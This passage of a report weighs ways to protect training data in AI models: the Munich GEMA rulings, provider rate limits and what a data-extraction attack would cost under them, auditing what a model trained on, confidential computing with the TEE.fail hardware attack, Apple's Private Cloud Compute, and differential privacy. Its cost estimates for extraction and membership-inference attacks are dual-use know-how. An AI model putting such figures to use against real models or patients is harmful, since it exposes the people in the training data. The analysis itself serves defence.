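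The court also ruled that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows companies to copy works to analyse them, does not cover copies that remain in the finished model. It ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in its models or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and refused the company's request for a six-month transition period.

In July 2026, the same court largely ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American music generator. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from storing the songs in its model's weights in Germany. It also held that Suno made the songs available to the public by offering the model, whether or not anyone retrieved them. Suno's website was hosted in the United States, but the company kept copies of the model on German servers so it could respond quickly to users there. Moving these copies abroad might affect which country's law applies, but it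 would not make the songs harder to extract.

The case also shows how a commercial query limit works in practice. For each song, GEMA's staff and lawyers asked Suno to generate music from the lyrics, title and style, repeating the same request between 4 and 176 times. Suno produces two recordings per request and gives free users ten recordings a day, so 176 requests would take one free account just over five weeks. The $10 monthly plan allows 500 recordings, enough for all 176 requests. GEMA says it chose the recordings that showed the copying most clearly, so these numbers don't measure how many requests it took to get the first recognisable version. The recordings were simplified versions of the songs, which can infringe copyright without being exact enough to count as training-data extraction.

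The law is not settled. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the law firm commentary *GEMA v Suno AI* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026). German legal scholars also disagree about the ruling. Hofmann finds it convincing in essence, while Peukert objects that a model's weights do not represent any particular work (both cited in Förster, 2026).

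The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion at about the same time, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It ruled that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not contain or reproduce copyrighted works, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. Carlini and colleagues did recover training images from Stable Diffusion, but a court decides on the evidence and legal claims before it, and a model that has memorised some images has not necessarily memorised a particular claimant's.

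The EU Court of Justice may decide some of these questions for the whole EU. Meese (2025) points to a related case there, C-250/25, in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. Until a higher court rules otherwise, a company operating in Germany can't assume that keeping a model on its own servers protects it from a claim over what the weights contain.

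## What the measures cost in security, usability and money

Query limits and hosting also affect legitimate users. A strict limit can stop a company from doing its work, or a researcher from checking what a model has memorised. Hosting protects people whose data was used for training, but it requires users to send their own data to a server.

### How strict commercial query limits are

The earlier calculations used a limit of 100 queries a day, but services for software developers allow far more. The table shows the standard limits for paying customers, from the lowest tier to the highest, as given in OpenAI's *Rate limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Google's Gemini documentation.

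| Provider and models | Requests a minute | Spending cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (Astra, Sol and Terra) | 5,000 to 15,000 | $500 to $200,000 a month |
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.x) | 4,000 to 13,000 | $500 to $200,000 a month |
| Google (Gemini) | Shown only in the customer's account | $250 to over $100,000 |

These limits would hardly slow an extraction attack. An attacker would need 4.6 million queries for a 99% chance of extracting a passage that a model produces once in a million tries. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the company's most capable model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the model answered without reasoning first, a query with 50 input and 50 output tokens would cost about a quarter of a cent, and the whole attack about $11,000. A customer on the lowest paid tier would need 22 months to spend that much. But OpenAI moves customers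 to the highest tier once they have bought $500 of credit, and on that tier the attack would take about five hours.

Limits on generated text are also loose. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Fable is 100,000 output tokens a minute, which is nearly the length of an 80,000-word novel (roughly 107,000 tokens).

Providers set these limits mainly for reasons other than protecting training data. OpenAI wants to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and keep its servers from overloading. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests. Anthropic and Google give similar reasons, and none of the three mentions training data.

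A limit low enough to hinder extraction would make these services useless to many customers. All three providers apply their limits to a whole organisation or project instead of to each user. If a group of hospitals had 200 doctors who each sent 30 requests a day, it would need 6,000 requests a day. A limit of 100 a day would allow one request for every two doctors.

Rate limits have become much looser. OpenAI raised the limit for GPT-5's lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*), and the lowest tier for its main models now allows a million. An older version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 50 requests a minute for the Claude Sonnet 4 line, which now gets at least 1,000.

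Providers can set stricter limits for new accounts. Anthropic may start new customers below its standard limits, partly to prevent fraud. Google opens its highest tier only to customers who have spent $1,000 and made their first payment at least 30 days earlier. This makes it slower and more expensive to assemble many accounts with high limits, but it also delays honest start-ups that need high limits. OpenAI advises companies that build products on its models to limit each of their own users, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds the limit. Manual review disrupts heavy users less than blocking does, but it takes staff time.

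### What outside auditors need

Researchers who want to know what a commercial model trained on have to query it, often many times. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that needs relatively few queries. The audit tests whether a model has trained on a given collection of text, such as the questions in a benchmark. This is membership inference for a whole collection instead of a single record.

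The auditor has the model predict the next token of a document twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with extracts from three similar documents placed before that text. The extracts usually help a model predict text it has never seen. If the model has memorised the document, they help less and may cause it to get a token wrong that it would otherwise have predicted correctly.

The extracts change the prediction at only about a tenth of positions, so the auditor saves queries by choosing positions where a change is more likely. Lau and colleagues use up to 16 positions in each of 100 documents, which takes at most

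100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200

queries per collection. Auditing five commercial models cost them at most $133.06 altogether, of which $73.59 went on Claude Opus 4.5. At 100 queries a day, a single collection would take 32 days per model. Current commercial limits are no obstacle to an audit of this size.

Losing token probabilities hurts auditors more. Providers restricted them partly to prevent model stealing, but many of the best methods for detecting training data depend on them. Lau and colleagues compared their text-only audit with such methods on open models. In the table, the score for collections is the chance that a collection the model trained on ranks above one it did not train on, so 0.5 is guessing. The percentages are the share of individual training documents each method found while wrongly flagging 5% of other documents.

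| Test | Text-only audit | Best method with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collections, existing models | 0.952 | 0.961 |
| Collections, random assignment | 0.858 | 0.951 |
| Single documents, existing models | 17.3% | 35.0% |
| Single documents, random assignment | 12.0% | 47.7% |

In the tests with random assignment, the researchers fine-tuned models on randomly chosen collections, so the age or style of a text could not give away the answer. For whole collections, an auditor can manage fairly well without probabilities. An author who wants to know about one article loses much more. (An older text-only method found 21.8% of single documents in the last test, which is still less than half the rate with probabilities.)

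The audit worked poorly on the commercial models. It requires prefill, a feature that lets a customer write the beginning of the model's answer and have the model continue it. Even with prefill, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, and the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. More queries would not have fixed this. The results for two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6 did not clearly separate likely training data from text published in 2026. Some providers have since withdrawn prefill from newer models.

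Restricting prefill and probabilities can also hinder attackers, so a provider may not want to restore access for everyone, but it could grant access to vetted auditors under contract. The risk would be fairly small for audits like this one, because the auditor must already have the documents and cannot use the method to discover unknown text.

### What users lose when a model runs on a server

A hosted model doesn't work without a connection, which matters on a plane, in a rural clinic or during a network failure. Users also have to wait for the network and sometimes for other users. However, a server can run a larger model than a phone can, and may generate each word faster.

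The wait depends heavily on how busy the server is. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. With 32 requests in progress at once, the median wait for the first token was 2.9 seconds in the server's ordinary mode. They did not run the model on a phone or laptop, so the test does not show whether local use would be faster.

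A company that ships a model pays to develop and distribute it, but its customers supply the computer and electricity to run it. If the company hosts the model instead, it pays for every answer. If the 200 doctors' 6,000 daily requests each had 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, OpenAI's most capable model would cost $216 a day, or $54,000 over 250 working days. The cheaper model that OpenAI recommends for everyday work would cost $13,500 over the same period. These prices include the provider's profit. A hospital that hosted its own model would pay for servers and staff instead.

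Kang (2025), in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data*, reproduces figures from 2022 that put the cost of analysing Wikipedia at $59 with a model on rented Amazon servers and $300,000 through a commercial service. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They do not account for differences in quality, since Kang notes that nobody could then run a model as good as GPT-4 on their own servers. Both options used a data centre, so the comparison is of little use for estimating the cost of running a model on users' devices.

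Users also depend on the provider's decisions. In *Clarification on Gemini API free-tier quota reduction and paid-tier stability*, a customer complains that Google sharply reduced the number of free requests and asks whether the change is permanent. Google does not guarantee its stated limits, according to its documentation. When a customer reaches the spending cap, Anthropic suspends service until the next month unless it agrees to raise the cap. A provider can also retire a model, which is a serious problem for a hospital that has spent months testing a diagnostic tool built on it. Someone with a copy of the weights can keep using the same version.

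### Users' inputs as a new target

A hosted service can also leak the conversations it stores. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but someone else could have copied it first. A leak like this can expose the conversations of many thousands of people, whereas a stolen phone typically exposes one person's.

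A provider can reduce this risk by deleting conversations quickly, but it needs records to detect extraction attempts and investigate leaks. It could keep request times, account numbers and alerts for months while deleting most of the text after a few days. It could then still spot an account that sends thousands of requests, but might miss an attacker who asks about one person occasionally over a year.

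A server also holds the weights, so someone who breaks into it may be able to take them along with the logs. A provider that hosts the model has far fewer copies to defend than one that ships it, so it can afford much stronger protection for each. Hosting still offers little protection if employees or the cloud company can read the server's memory.

### Confidential computing in data centres

Confidential computing is meant to keep data secret from the company that operates the server. It uses enclaves, like those on phones, but can protect a whole virtual machine and its attached graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that a server normally holds prompts, answers and weights in readable form while it works. With confidential computing, the hardware encrypts them with keys the server's operating system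 never receives.

Customers also need to know that they are using a protected server. The hardware therefore measures the software it loads and signs the result, which is called attestation. A customer can check the signature and measurement before sending any data.

For a hospital that rents servers, running the model in an enclave protects the weights and patients' inputs from the cloud company. As with an enclave on a phone, this does not stop attackers from extracting training data through queries. It also doesn't stop the software inside the enclave from keeping logs.

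Measurements of the cost vary widely:

| Study | Processor | Loss of speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrapek and Copik | Nvidia H100 | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | 15% to 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200 | 1% to 3% when well configured, 30% to 40% with standard software |

The first row comes from Chrapek and Copik (2025). *Confidential LLM Inference* found that the loss shrank as requests became longer or more numerous. Wang and colleagues report larger percentages, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower speed, which gives the extra capacity a provider would need to serve the same number of users. At a fixed rate of requests, the wait for the first token also rose by 22% to 28%.

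Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown to communication with the graphics processor. Each instruction from the main processor took 3.5 millionths of a second in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. Generating a token can take well over a hundred such instructions. In a simulation with 181 instructions, confidential mode was 2.4 times slower, but only 4% slower when the software bundled them into one. This may explain why the studies disagree, since they used different software as well as hardware.

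Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. Their best results required changes to the standard software. They assume that the protection works and measure only its overhead. Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, which checks a computer's software as it starts, so their server was less secure than a real service should be.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on this protection that uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot. The device costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The attackers record encrypted data on its way to memory and build a dictionary that links recurring encrypted values to the original data. They can then obtain the keys that sign attestations and convince a customer that an unprotected graphics processor is protected.

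Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must be able to physically open the server and control its operating system. A remote hacker usually can't open the server, but a dishonest cloud company can do both. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that Intel does not design its enclaves to resist this kind of physical attack. Confidential computing therefore protects better against remote hackers and other customers on the same machine than against the cloud company itself.

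### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for AI requests that are too complex for an iPhone or Mac. It is designed to protect users' inputs, even from Apple's own staff. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) lists its five requirements:

| Requirement | What it means for a user |
| --- | --- |
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it and then deletes it |
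| Enforceable guarantees | The protection depends on technology, not just on company policy |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff have no special way to look inside a running server |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the wider system |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can check which software the servers run |

Before a device gives a server the key to a request, it checks the server's attestation and looks for the attested software in a public log. Apple cannot quietly remove entries from this log. Apple also publishes the software and gives researchers an environment for testing it, so outsiders can learn much more about this service than about an ordinary AI service.

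The attestation proves only that a server runs an approved program, so someone has to inspect the code to check whether the program deletes requests or obeys any other policy. The server must also decrypt a request to answer it, so a software error could expose the contents. Outsiders have begun to examine the system. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the part that runs on mobile devices and sent their own queries to the model. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), which involves the accountants Ernst & Young, covers Apple's controls for setting up the servers.

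One researcher has already found a serious flaw, and Apple paid them $150,000 for reporting it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, records that an attacker with a privileged network position might have been able to obtain sensitive information. According to Cyber Security News, the flaw could let an attacker write files with full administrative rights while a server was starting, and redirect data about its activity to an outside computer. ThreatCluster reports that the flaw did not expose the text of requests or answers, but did expose their length and timing, which might help to identify users. The researcher used Apple's test environment, so publishing the software helped to get the flaw fixed. No criminal is known to have used it.

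In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, as it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is also keeping its own servers. Apple still approves the software, but users of the new servers must also rely on hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google. An error by any of these companies could weaken the protection.

Private Cloud Compute doesn't reduce what Apple's models have memorised. If one of them had memorised a stranger's phone number, the system could still disclose it privately to whoever asked.

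### The price of private training

Differential privacy works no matter who holds the model, so a developer can give users a model trained with it and let them keep their inputs on their own devices.

DP-SGD lowers accuracy and requires more computation. Ordinary training needs only the combined effect of a batch of examples, while DP-SGD has to limit the influence of each example separately, which takes more memory and time. The added noise also makes learning less efficient, so developers compensate with much larger batches. Accuracy can fall severely, as it did for van der Maaten and Hannun's photograph classifiers.

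Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights released in September 2025, with differential privacy from the start, at an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation when it gave the model 50 tokens of a training document and checked whether it produced the next 50. But the company judged the model about as useful as those trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

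If a random ten-digit number appears in only one of those stretches, VaultGemma's ε and its δ of about one in nine billion limit the chance of producing the number in one guess to about one in 1.2 billion. No query limit can guarantee this for a number that an ordinary model has memorised well. The developer would still have to remove duplicates first, because repetition weakens the bound.

Confidential computing slows a server by a few per cent for as long as the service runs, but doesn't affect the quality of the answers. Private training makes the model's answers somewhat worse. A developer can reduce this loss by starting from a model trained on other data, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues did. The other data isn't protected, so this works best when it contains nothing sensitive.

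### A hospital's diagnostic model

A hypothetical specialist hospital has trained a model on scans of 20,000 patients with a stigmatised disease and wants 200 doctors at partner clinics to use it. The model is small enough to run on a laptop. The hospital could distribute copies of the model, host it for anyone who opens an account, or host it only for those 200 doctors, with a limit of 40 queries a day each. A doctor normally needs about 30 a day.

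The main danger is membership inference, because knowing that someone's scan was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. The attacker must already have a scan of the person, as an insurer or a former employer's medical service might. The best attacks need only one query per person, but they also need similar scans to train comparison models.

| | Ship it | Host it openly | Host it for named doctors |
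| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works without a connection | Yes | No | No |
| Where new patients' scans go | Nowhere | The hospital's server | The hospital's server |
| People an attacker can check in a day | No limit | 5,000, with 50 accounts at 100 queries each | 40, with one stolen login |
| If the hospital discovers a leak | It cannot recall the copies | It can withdraw the model | It can withdraw the model and trace the account |

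Shipping the model is the cheapest option and the best one for new patients, because their scans never leave the clinic. But one dishonest employee could make a permanent copy of the model, so shipping is a poor choice for the 20,000 people in the training data. Open hosting protects those people only slightly better, and it also collects scans from patients at clinics the hospital doesn't know. It would make sense only if many unknown doctors needed the model and tests had found very little leakage.

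Hosting for named doctors is the best choice for the model as it stands. With a limit of 40 queries a day, a thief with one login could still check 10,000 people in 250 working days, so the hospital should also look for unusual patterns, such as 40 scans sent at three in the morning. If the hospital discovers the theft after a week, the thief will have checked at most 280 people. The limit leaves each doctor ten spare queries on a normal day, and a colleague at the hospital should be able to raise it quickly during an outbreak.

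Before opening the service, the hospital should try attacking the model through the same interface the doctors will use. It could also replace exact probabilities with broad bands such as low, medium and high risk. This would hinder some attacks, but not those that need only a label, and doctors would lose information they might want in borderline cases. If the hospital rents its server, confidential computing is worth a slowdown of a few per cent, since a classifier used 6,000 times a day needs little computing power.

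The hospital should also train a version with differential privacy and measure how many cases it misses. If the clinics see 1,000 patients with the disease each year, each percentage-point drop in detection would mean ten more missed diagnoses a year. A five-point drop would be hard to justify when hosting is available. If the drop is close to zero, the hospital could ship the private version to every clinic, and doctors could use it without a connection or a query limit.
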